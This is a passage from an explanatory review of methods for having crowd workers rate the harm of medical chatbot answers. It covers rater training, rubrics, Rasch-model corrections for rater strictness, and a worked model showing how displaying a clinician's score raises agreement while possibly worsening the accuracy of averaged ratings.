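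These raters were professionals, who may have less to gain from training. *Workplace-based assessment* suggests that training often disappoints because it ignores the standards raters already hold. Crowd workers are unlikely to have firm standards for judging advice about swollen calves, so training may work better for them, but this is a guess.

In the image-labelling tasks in *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), crowd workers who saw examples were almost always more accurate than those who saw none, and ambiguous examples helped more than random ones. Workers probably learn more from an answer on the border between 3 and 4 than from one that recommends a lethal dose. This fits the review of clinical exams, where calibration seemed to help most with borderline performances. But clinicians are also most likely to disagree about borderline answers, so workers may learn one person's habits if a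 single clinician scored the examples. Examples that several clinicians have scored separately and then discussed would be safer.

### Examples matched to the new item

A worker who has studied ten scored answers may find that none resembles the next answer they have to rate. Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020) tried to solve this in *DEXA* by choosing new examples for every item. Their crowd workers highlighted the words in medical abstracts that described a trial's participants, treatments or outcomes. The workers saw each sentence beside the three most similar sentences from a collection experts had already labelled.

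The researchers took the examples from 150 abstracts and tested workers on 426 sentences from 41 other abstracts, so workers could not copy the expert's answer. The average kappa between individual workers and the experts was 0.68, compared with 0.40 for workers in an earlier study who had only general instructions and a few fixed examples.

The table compares the experts' labels with the crowd's combined labels. The method of combining them gives more weight to workers who seem reliable.

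| What workers highlighted | Kappa, 3 labels with matched examples | Kappa, 3 labels without | Kappa, all labels without (about 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Treatments | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Outcomes | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

For treatments and outcomes, three workers with matched examples did at least as well as about eleven without them. But Zlabinger and colleagues didn't assign workers to the two methods at random. They reused the earlier study's labels, which came from different people using a different interface. The examples also stayed on the screen throughout, so we can't tell from the results whether workers would have done as well if the examples had been removed.

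Matched examples could work for severity scores, but similar wording might be a poor basis for matching. Two answers about calf pain can use nearly the same words even though only one tells the user to see a doctor. A worker who relied on the wording would give both the same score.

### Tests before and during the job

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) gave its crowd workers unusually thorough training. The workers first labelled ten examples, with prepared feedback on both right and wrong answers, and then had an hour-long phone call with the researchers. Each worker next labelled 20 randomly chosen items. The researchers checked these by hand, let two workers go, and gave the others more feedback. Later they spot-checked each remaining worker at least twice, looking at 20 or more posts each time.

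This process produced the Reddit ratings in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, where the crowd agreed most closely with the empathy experts. The training may explain that agreement, but so may the simple three-grade scale. Workers who rated the Lend an Ear dataset had also seen worked examples, but they agreed with the experts much less.

Training every worker by phone for an hour is expensive. *CoRefi* (2020), a tool for marking which phrases in a text refer to the same thing, automates part of the training by giving workers feedback as they practise. Its developers still recommend some personal feedback.

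Once workers have qualified, the evaluator can mix answers that clinicians have already scored into the workers' tasks, without saying which ones they are. Very easy check items, like those in the study of suggested themes for conversations, mostly catch people who have stopped reading. Check items for harm should include some answers that sound sensible but aren't.

The pass mark also has to allow for disagreement among the experts. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study would often have failed a test based on one another's severity scores. An evaluator could compare each worker's scores with the average of several clinicians' scores over 20 or more items, since a single mismatch may be a clinician's mistake.

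Feedback on check items lets workers keep learning, but each item loses its value as a test once a worker has seen the correct score, and workers may share scores with each other. The evaluator therefore needs one set of items for feedback and another whose correct scores stay hidden. Workers' results on the second set can show whether they have learned to judge new outputs or have only memorised the scores they were shown.

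Workers' standards can drift, too. They may become more lenient as they get tired, or stricter after a run of bad answers, so the evaluator should retest them during a long job. Workers can also improve. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers had become more accurate by the time the researchers tested the pool again. Experts' standards can drift as well. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, cites Shankar and colleagues' finding that people refine their criteria as they work. If a worker's scores no longer match the clinicians', the evaluator should have the clinicians rescore a few old answers before concluding that the worker has changed.

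Exam companies invest heavily in this kind of system for scoring essays and spoken answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, cite research that found few large differences in strictness within the companies' large pools of trained raters. They warn that people evaluating AI often use smaller, less trained groups, where a few unusual raters can affect the results much more.

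### Scale descriptors and rubrics

A scale descriptor, such as "4: could cause serious injury if the user follows the advice", applies to any answer. A rubric lists what an answer to a particular question should contain. For the calf question, that might include mentioning a possible blood clot and telling the user to see a doctor promptly. Both can convey expert judgement, but the worker still has to read the answer and decide on the grade, whereas a clinician's score of 4 for that answer already gives them the grade.

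Descriptors may not be enough for raters without the relevant knowledge. A worker who has never heard of a clot in the leg can understand "serious injury" and still enter a 2. Even experienced people can struggle. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search-dog handlers, found that a written list of benchmarks was insufficient for at least some raters and suggests adding examples and discussion.

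A rubric gives the worker more of what the clinician knows. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) tested the effect of rubrics, though all its raters were language models. Four models wrote treatment advice for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, with and without reference documents, and then scored the advice on seven questions, such as whether it got the dose right.

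In one version, the models gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100, using general descriptions of what different scores meant. In the other, they gave each required element in a patient-specific rubric 0, 1 or 2 points, and the researchers converted the total to a score out of 100. Senior diabetes specialists had validated the rubric.

| Result | General descriptions only | Patient-specific rubric |
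|---|---|---|
| Average score, range across questions | 74 to 78 | 27 to 66 |
| Gap between advice written with and without documents, range across questions | 10 to 17 points | 20 to 72 points |
| Effect of telling raters to be lenient or strict, range across models | 1.3 to 3.5 points | 4.2 to 8.2 points |

The rubrics made the spread of scores (the interquartile range) 1.68 to 3.67 times wider, depending on the question. They made the gap between the two kinds of advice 1.76 to 5.10 times wider. They also reversed the ranking of two models, with Gemma-4's advice scoring higher than Qwen-3.5's on every question without rubrics and lower on every question with them.

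Wider gaps aren't necessarily more accurate, and Baek and colleagues didn't compare the scores with clinicians' scores. They attribute the wider gaps to the documents helping the models cover the points the rubrics rewarded. But the scoring format also differed, and awarding 0, 1 or 2 points for each element may have spread the scores out regardless of what the elements were.

The last row of the table shows that an instruction to be strict made little difference to models that had no list of what to look for, and crowd workers may well respond the same way. Scores fell most on a question about whether Korean health insurance would cover the treatment, which depends on local rules that few raters of any kind would know. But a person may get tired or careless with a long checklist, and this experiment can't show how much that would matter.

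Rubrics can also spread an expert's mistakes. If the clinician who writes the calf rubric forgets about clots, all the workers who use it may miss them.

### Rating first and seeing the score second

Another option is for the platform to save the worker's initial rating, say a 2, before showing the clinician's 4. If the worker then revises the rating to a 3, the platform saves that too. The first rating records the worker's own judgment, and the revision can be used to calculate the weight on advice. If the platform kept only the 3, nobody could tell whether the worker had noticed the danger or followed the clinician.

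No published experiment seems to have used experts' severity scores to train crowd workers. The closest evidence may be a study by Kobayashi and colleagues, which Zlabinger and colleagues cite. Letting crowd workers in that study change their labels after seeing other workers' labels for the same item made them more accurate on later items. Workers might learn more from experts' scores, but they might also accept them with less thought.

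Trainers also have groups rate first and discuss afterward. In *When less is more*, university teachers rated a video of actors playing students, then discussed the items on which their ratings differed most. Rating independently first shows the trainer where people disagree, which they might hide if they had just heard the official score.

This method takes longer than collecting a single rating, and workers who know they will see the answer may put less effort into their first rating. They may also stick to that rating, as the health professionals did in Riva and colleagues' headache experiment, although Liu and colleagues' reviewers mostly corrected their scores when they had a good reason to. After a few rounds of feedback, workers are no longer untrained. That is fine if the aim is to train them, but it makes their initial ratings in later rounds a poor baseline for an experiment.

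Showing raters the expert score after they rate an answer also requires an expert score for each of those answers. If a clinician has already scored an answer, the evaluator may not need a crowd worker's rating of it. The method therefore makes most sense for practice and check items, with expert scores withheld or unavailable for the rest.

### Withholding scores, showing several, or asking for something else

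Withholding expert scores keeps the ratings independent and costs nothing extra, but raters then have to reduce a long, complicated answer to one number without any support. Dietz points out that experts tire, miss details and rate inconsistently under these conditions, and crowd workers are unlikely to do better. Training and rubrics offer some support without revealing a score. So do search results and quotations, which helped the less practised fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study.

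Showing workers several experts' scores instead of one would let them see how much the experts agree. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 suggest that the clinicians broadly agree, while 1, 4 and 5 suggest that one of them judged the answer quite differently. A sensible worker would move their own score further toward the experts' scores in the first case. But nobody seems to have tested whether crowd workers do this, and the evaluator would have to pay three clinicians for every answer.

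Raters who see three clinicians' scores may not discount a doubtful score correctly. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, workers saw an AI's reasoning and verdict. Those who also saw the percentage of the AI's runs that agreed followed its wrong verdicts only slightly less often. That percentage is a little like the share of a panel that agrees, though people may find three clinicians' scores easier to interpret.

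Dietz proposes that experts write the criteria for judging answers instead of scoring the answers themselves. In her prototype, an expert reads several systems' answers in random order, without the systems' names, and highlights or writes down the information that matters. A language model helps turn each note into a clear question, and the expert marks it as something an answer must have, should have or avoid. The expert can see which passages a question would match before settling on its wording. The language model then checks every answer against the list of questions.

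Crowd workers could do the matching instead. The NOHARM physicians agreed well on whether an answer included a particular action, and laypeople can probably judge this too when the wording is plain. It is much easier to tell whether the chatbot told someone with a swollen calf to see a doctor than to rate how dangerous its answer was.

The approach takes expert time for every new question, though the same list then works for any number of systems. It could also miss a danger the expert didn't foresee, such as a chatbot that recommends seeing a doctor and then adds a harmful home remedy. Dietz lets experts adjust the weights after seeing how the systems rank, so they can check whether the ranking matches their own judgement. This may catch errors in the list, but it could also lead experts to adjust the weights until their favourite system wins. She doesn't report a trial of the tool, so there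 is no evidence yet that it produces better scores.

### Correcting ratings afterwards

Evaluators can also leave the workers alone and adjust their ratings. The simplest way is to have clinicians and workers rate some of the same answers without seeing one another's scores, and then fit a straight line:

corrected rating = a + b × worker's rating

Suppose a worker scores 20 shared answers, and each rating is 1 point below the clinicians' average. Then a is 1 and b is 1. If the worker gives a new answer a 2, the corrected rating is 1 + 1 × 2, or 3.

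The slope b corrects for a worker who uses too little of the scale. For example, a worker might enter 2 when the clinicians average 1, 3 when they average 3, and 4 when they average 5. The line is then −3 + 2 × the worker's rating, which restores the clinicians' range of 1 to 5.

In real ratings, the gap between the worker and the clinicians varies from answer to answer. If its standard deviation is 1 point, the estimated average gap has a standard error of about 0.22 with 20 shared answers and 0.45 with five. A straight-line correction can also produce impossible grades. If the worker in the first example enters a 5, the corrected rating would be 6.

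#### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, avoids impossible grades by working with the odds of each grade. It also doesn't require every worker to rate the same answers. For a harm scale, one can write it like this:

log(probability of grade k / probability of grade k − 1) = answer's severity + rater's strictness − threshold for grade k

(Papers usually subtract the rater's term and call it "rater severity". If workers rate each answer on several questions, the model has another term for how hard it is to get a high score on each question.)

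Suppose the calf answer has a severity of 1 and the threshold between grades 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a worker of average strictness, set at 0, the log-odds of entering a 4 rather than a 3 are 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a 4 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 3. For a lenient worker with a strictness of −1, the log-odds are −0.5, so a 3 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 4. A 3 from the lenient worker is therefore evidence of a more harmful answer than a 3 from the average worker.

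The evaluator has only the grades, so software searches for the severities, strictness values and thresholds that best explain them. It can separate a strict worker from a harmful batch of answers only if the workers' batches overlap. If two separate groups of workers rate completely different sets of answers, a higher average in one group could mean harsher workers or worse answers.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used this overlap in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They had 11,143 crowd workers rate 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Each worker rated 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set. The estimates of the workers' strictness had a reliability of 94%, so nearly all the estimated variation in strictness reflected consistent differences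 between workers.

That doesn't show that the corrected scores were accurate. The model measures each worker's strictness relative to the others, so it can't detect when all of them are too lenient about medical advice. The evaluator has to supply the experts' standard separately.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) treated language models as new raters. They fixed the comments' scores and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from Kennedy and colleagues' human raters, then estimated only how the models used the scale, including how strict they were. An evaluator could likewise use clinicians' ratings to fix the severity of the shared answers, then estimate how strict each crowd worker is on the clinicians' scale.

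#### Whether correction changes the results

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After correction for rater severity, two systems that OpenAI had trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. The researchers conclude that strict raters had lowered those two systems' scores.

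This is a weak demonstration, which the researchers call a proof of concept. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every system's scores by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each system, so each fit has its own zero point, and they don't explain how they made the results comparable. There is also no outside standard for checking which ranking is right.

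### When correction fails

Adjusting a worker's scores can't make up for knowledge the worker lacks. Suppose the worker gives the calf answer a 2 because it seems a bit thin, and also gives a 2 to a thin but harmless answer about headaches. Adding 1 point raises both scores to 3. If the clinicians would have given the answers 4 and 1, the correction moves the first score closer to theirs and the second further away. After correction, a worker who misses dangers can match the clinicians on average and still be wrong about almost every answer.

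A single correction also assumes that a rater is equally strict about everything. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists was the harshest overall but the most lenient about harm. Sachdeva and Boudol found that language models' strictness also varied by question. Relative to their answers to milder questions, the models were much less likely than people to label a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. The evaluator can fit a separate correction for each topic, but each correction needs its own shared items.

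Most versions of the model also treat a rater's strictness as constant over time, assuming it doesn't depend on the order of the items (*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, 2026). If a rater is strict in the morning and lenient by evening, a correction based on their average strictness will be wrong at both times.

The worker must rate the shared answers without seeing the clinicians' scores, or the correction will be too small. Suppose the worker would normally score 1 point below the clinicians but moves halfway towards their scores after seeing them. The gap on the shared answers will be only half a point. The evaluator will then add half a point to new answers, which the worker rated without help, and leave them half a point too low. A correction fitted before training will be too large for ratings made afterwards, because it will still add a point for leniency that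 the worker has unlearned.

Some of these failures are detectable. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares raters' scores with the ones its Rasch model predicts, and large mismatches can flag raters or items that don't fit. But a model can fit well and still have the wrong standard. The more direct test is to fit the correction without some of the answers the clinicians scored, then check whether it brings workers' ratings of those answers closer to the clinicians' scores.

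## What shared scores do to agreement and accuracy

Suppose 25 crowd workers rate the chatbot's advice about the swollen calf, and all of them see the same score of 4 from a clinician. They will probably agree more than they would have without it, and each worker's rating may well be more accurate, but the average of the 25 ratings can still become less accurate. A small model shows how and when this happens.

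### A constructed example

Let t be the true severity of an answer, d the clinician's error on it and e a worker's own error. A worker who sees the clinician's score and has a pull of w enters

rating = (1 − w)(t + e) + w(t + d) = t + (1 − w)e + wd

Each worker has a different e, but everyone who sees the score takes on the same d.

Because the clinician's error varies from answer to answer but is the same for every worker, the ICC counts it as a real difference between answers:

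ICC = (var t + w² var d) / (var t + w² var d + (1 − w)² var e)

For example, t, d and e could have variances of 1, 0.25 and 1, which are invented numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. With a pull of 0.5, the total variance of a rating is then 1 + 0.0625 + 0.25 = 1.3125, and the ICC is 1.0625 / 1.3125, or about 0.81.

| Result | No score shown (w = 0) | Clinician's score shown (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
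| ICC for single ratings | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| One rating's correlation with true severity | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Correlation of the mean of 25 ratings with true severity | 0.981 | 0.966 |
| Average squared error of that mean | 0.040 | 0.073 |

The squared correlation with true severity is the share of variation in ratings that comes from true severity, so it can be compared with the ICC. Both figures are 0.50 without the clinician's score, but with it the squared correlation rises to 0.76 and the ICC to 0.81. The 0.05 difference is the share of variation that comes from the clinician's error, which the workers now share.

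That gap is small because this clinician is accurate. If the clinician were typically off by two points, so that the variance of d was 4, the same pull would raise the ICC to 0.89. One rating's correlation with true severity would fall to 0.67, which is lower than when workers see no score. Agreement is higher with a less accurate clinician because the workers share more error.

### Why the average can get worse

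Averaging cancels errors that differ between workers, but it can't cancel an error they all have. With n workers, the average squared error of the mean rating is

(1 − w)² var e / n + w² var d

With 25 workers and no displayed score, the mean squared error of the workers' average score is 1/25, or 0.04. When they see the good clinician's score and the pull is 0.5, their own errors contribute only 0.01, but the clinician's error adds 0.0625 regardless of the number of workers. The total error nearly doubles to 0.0725, although the correlation falls by only 0.015.

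The two conditions break even when

n = (2 − w) var e / (w var d)

which here is 1.5 / 0.125, or 12 workers. With fewer than 12, the displayed score makes the average more accurate. Evaluators often pay for only three or five ratings per answer, and with five the error falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

However, an evaluator could get the same benefit without showing anyone the score. The anchored average is a blend of the workers' unaided average and the clinician's score, so the evaluator can collect blind ratings and blend in the clinician's score afterwards. The evaluator can then also choose the best weight for the clinician's score, which workers could not be expected to know. It is 0.8 with one worker, 0.44 with five and 0.14 with 25. Showing the score is better than blending only if it changes how workers read the answer, for example by prompting them to check again for a danger they missed,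 an effect the model leaves out.

It also assumes that the clinician's score influences every worker equally, that all workers see the same score from one clinician for each answer, and that the scale has no top or bottom. Errors must average zero and be unrelated to severity or to one another.

The last of these matters most. If hardly any layperson knows that a swollen calf can mean a blood clot, 25 workers will make much the same mistake and averaging won't remove it. If the workers in the example also share an error that varies from answer to answer, the clinician's score improves even the average of 25 once the typical size of that error exceeds about 0.21 points. That is a low threshold for medical answers. The fall from 0.981 to 0.966 is therefore best read as a possibility, most likely where the crowd's mistakes are unrelated. Blind ratings aren't a perfect measure of agreement either,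 because the ICC would count this shared error as a real difference between answers.

### Checking an expert against workers who saw the score

An evaluator might check the clinician's scores by comparing them with the crowd's, but the comparison is circular if the workers have seen the clinician's scores. The table gives the correlation between one worker's ratings and the clinician's scores, using the same invented variances as before.

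| Clinician | Worker hasn't seen the scores | Worker has seen the scores (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Typically off by half a point | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Typically off by two points | 0.32 | 0.89 |

The blind ratings show which clinician is better. The anchored ratings make the two look equally good, with the worse one very slightly ahead.

The circularity also inflates the workers' apparent accuracy. If the evaluator uses the good clinician's scores as the standard, the mean of 25 ratings correlates with those scores at 0.88 when the workers rate blind and at 0.97 when they see them. The evaluator would report an improvement, even though the correlation with true severity has fallen.

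*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* measured this kind of circularity in grammar annotation. The researchers made three answer keys for the same 360 sentences. People produced one key by correcting another person's analysis, and the other two by correcting the output of a program, Turbo for one and RBG for the other. The researchers then graded both programs against each key. The table gives the share of words for which the program chose both the right grammatical link and label.

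| How people made the correct answers | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| By correcting a person's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| By correcting Turbo's analysis | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| By correcting RBG's analysis | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two programs were about equally accurate by the human standard, but each was clearly ahead when the answer key was a corrected version of its own output. Both also scored higher on each other's standard than on the human one, presumably because they made some of the same mistakes and the annotators correcting their output missed them. The five annotators were linguistics students with two months of training and several months of practice, so the problem isn't limited to careless crowd workers. GPT-4's suggested themes for conversations similarly scored higher when researchers graded them against the answers of workers who had seen the suggestions.

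### The same number on every answer

A displayed number doesn't raise the ICC if it is the same for every answer. Suppose the screen always shows the value c, and all the workers move the same share of the way towards it:

rating = (1 − w)(t + e) + wc

The average rating moves towards c. The differences between answers and the differences between workers shrink by the same factor. With a pull of 0.5, both variances fall from 1 to 0.25, so the ICC stays at 0.50. If some workers move further than others, they end up closer to c on every answer, which usually lowers the versions of the ICC that count constant gaps between workers as disagreement.

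In Santhanam and colleagues' experiment, where the reference always had a score of 100, an equal pull therefore doesn't by itself explain why agreement usually rose. A shared unit might explain the rise, but the researchers took logarithms of the ratings before calculating the ICC. If one worker rates out of 10 and another out of 100, taking logarithms turns the tenfold difference between their ratings into a constant gap. Only some versions of the ICC count such gaps as disagreement, and the researchers don't state which version they used.

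Because the ratings were compared as logarithms, the pull toward the reference could itself also have reduced the measured disagreement. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between ratings of 1 and 10 is as large as the gap between 10 and 100. If ratings of 1 and 10 both move a third of the way to 100, they become 34 and 40, and the gap almost disappears. A few workers who entered very low numbers could have caused much of the disagreement in the groups without a reference.

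### Tests with group estimates

Nobody seems to have tested this model on severity ratings. The closest evidence comes from research on whether groups estimate more accurately when members can see one another's answers. Much of this research uses questions with known answers, so it doesn't need to treat an expert as the standard.

#### Company earnings

The closest test is in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019). The researchers worked with Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings per share. Users could normally see other people's forecasts and the current average before entering their own. In 2015, the site hid these from randomly chosen users for selected companies. The researchers matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see them.

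Individual forecasts were slightly more accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share, when users could see other users' forecasts. But the average of the forecasts made without seeing others was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, which looks like a mistake, because an ordinary one-sided binomial test gives about 0.02. The evidence is reasonable, but weaker than they suggest.

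In a pilot covering 13 earnings announcements, users could also revise their blind forecasts after seeing the others. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate in ten cases and the revised average in two, with one tie, but most of the wins were tiny. Judging by the published errors, the blind average's ten wins add up to 3.2 cents, and its two losses, almost entirely from one company, add up to the same amount. The average error was therefore about 23 cents either way.

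To explain how better forecasts can make a worse average, Da and Huang use an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the individual estimates and their mean. Suppose two workers rate an answer 2 and 5 when its true severity is 4. Their squared errors are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. Each rating is 1.5 from the mean of 3.5, so the diversity is 2.25. The squared error of the mean is 2.5 − 2.25, or 0.25.

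A displayed score usually reduces both individual error and diversity, and the average becomes less accurate if diversity falls by more than individual error. In the constructed example with 25 workers, individual error falls from 1 to 0.31, but diversity falls from 0.96 to 0.24. Da and Huang found the same pattern in their pilot, where the revised forecasts were individually more accurate for ten of the 13 announcements but much less diverse.

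The site's most influential users, whose forecasts others looked at most, were no more accurate than anyone else. But people relied less on their own information when the page included those users' forecasts, and the influential users' early errors tended to persist in the final average. This part of the study was observational, but it suggests that a number can influence people because of who gave it, whether or not that person is usually right. Clinicians presumably deserve more influence than these users did.

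#### Agreement without improvement

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students answered questions such as how many murders took place in Switzerland in 2006. They worked in groups of 12 and gave five estimates for each question. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing. Seeing other estimates made the students' answers much less diverse and the students more confident, but didn't significantly reduce the group's error.

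The title somewhat overstates this result. Social influence didn't make the groups' estimates less accurate, and according to a footnote, the error fell slightly. But the students' estimates became less diverse, and the students gained confidence that their accuracy didn't justify. An evaluator who sees a high ICC could likewise become more confident in the ratings than their accuracy justifies.

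If all workers move the same fraction of the way towards their group's average score, the average doesn't change. For example, two workers who enter 2 and 5 and then move halfway to 3.5 end up at 2.75 and 4.25, which still average 3.5. They agree more, but their average is no more accurate. Moving towards a clinician's score can change the average, because that score brings in information from outside the group, along with the clinician's error.

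#### When influence helps

Influence can also improve a group's average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, studied people who made estimates in different communication networks. Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, reports that group estimates of quantities such as calories improved in decentralised networks, where no one has more influence than anyone else, and got worse in centralised ones. The average could improve if people with poor estimates moved further towards it than people with good ones, whereas an equal pull on everyone would leave it unchanged.

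A clinician's score that every worker sees is more like a centralised network, with one person at the centre. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) describe such a group's estimate with almost the same formula as the one above. It blends one influential person's estimate with the plain average of everyone's, and the influential person's weight depends on how centralised the network is. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that neither kind of network was always better. Centralised influence tended to hurt when people's first estimates were roughly normally distributed, and to help when they had a long tail of very high values.

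The reason is that a few wild guesses can ruin a plain average. In Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, the average first estimate of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Almost any single member of the group would have been a better guide. Nobody can enter 2,644 on a scale from 1 to 5, so severity ratings are closer to the case where central influence hurts. (On an open-ended scale like Santhanam and colleagues', wild values are possible.)

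But the influential person in Almaatouq and colleagues' model is a random member of the group. A clinician should be more accurate than a random crowd worker, which is a reason to show the score. The clinician also may not share the crowd's biases. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that when a crowd is biased, people who see one another's estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value. If crowd workers are too lenient about medical advice, showing them each other's ratings would make them agree on lenient grades, while a clinician's score could pull them away. In the constructed example, showing the score reduces the squared error of the average of 25 ratings if the workers are too lenient by more than about 0.21 points. If the leniency is constant and the evaluator knows about it, they can also correct for it afterwards.

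These experiments therefore support the parts of the model more firmly than they support any prediction about a particular rating task. They show that showing people estimates makes their answers less diverse, often makes individuals more accurate, and doesn't reliably improve the average. Whether a clinician's score would improve a crowd's average depends on how many workers rate each answer, how far they move toward the clinician's score, how accurate the clinician is, and how many mistakes the workers share.

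### What an evaluation should report

Two very different groups of raters can produce an ICC of 0.81. In the first, the workers saw no scores and are good raters, with an error variance of about 0.24. The mean of 25 of their ratings would correlate with true severity at 0.995. The second is the group in the constructed example, who are much worse raters on their own and whose anchored mean correlates with true severity at 0.966. Readers can't tell from the ICC which group produced it, so an evaluation report has to include what the raters saw.

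That description needs to tell readers whether the raters saw a number, a highlighted error, a written reason or some combination, and who they were told it came from. It should also say whether every rater saw the same expert's score for an answer, since a shared error distorts the average more than several separate ones. "Blind" needs a definition too, because Estimize's blind users couldn't see each other's forecasts but could still see the average forecast from Wall Street analysts.

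The report should also say whether the raters saw the scores before the job, while rating or after entering a first rating. If the platform saved first ratings, the evaluator should publish them with the final ones so that readers can calculate agreement and the average for both.

The most useful extra number is the agreement on answers that the workers rated without seeing a score. The evaluator should choose these answers at random, so that a gap between the two ICCs doesn't just reflect a different mix of answers. The workers may have learned from the scores on other answers, so their blind ratings may not show how they would have rated with no exposure. Measuring that would take a separate group who never see any scores.

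Evaluators can ask raters to revise existing work and still measure agreement fairly if each rater revises a different version. For 300 sentences in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, two people annotated each sentence from scratch, and two others each corrected one of the versions. No one saw both versions, so copying couldn't have raised the agreement between them. Agreement still rose from 88.3% to 90.3%, presumably because the reviewers removed mistakes. Riley and colleagues also kept their groups of translators separate to rule out copying.

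Any claim about accuracy also has to say where the standard came from and whether the raters had seen it. For an evaluation of medical chatbots, all of this might fit into a few sentences:

Five crowd workers rated each of 500 answers for harm from 1 to 5. For 400 answers chosen at random, the workers saw a score from one clinician, labelled as a clinician's, before they rated. The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC), which counts constant gaps between raters as disagreement, was 0.81 for those answers and 0.50 for the other 100. We measured accuracy against the average score of three other clinicians, whose scores the workers never saw.

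The figures are invented, but a reader of such a paragraph would know that most of the agreement above 0.50 appeared only when raters could see the clinician's score.
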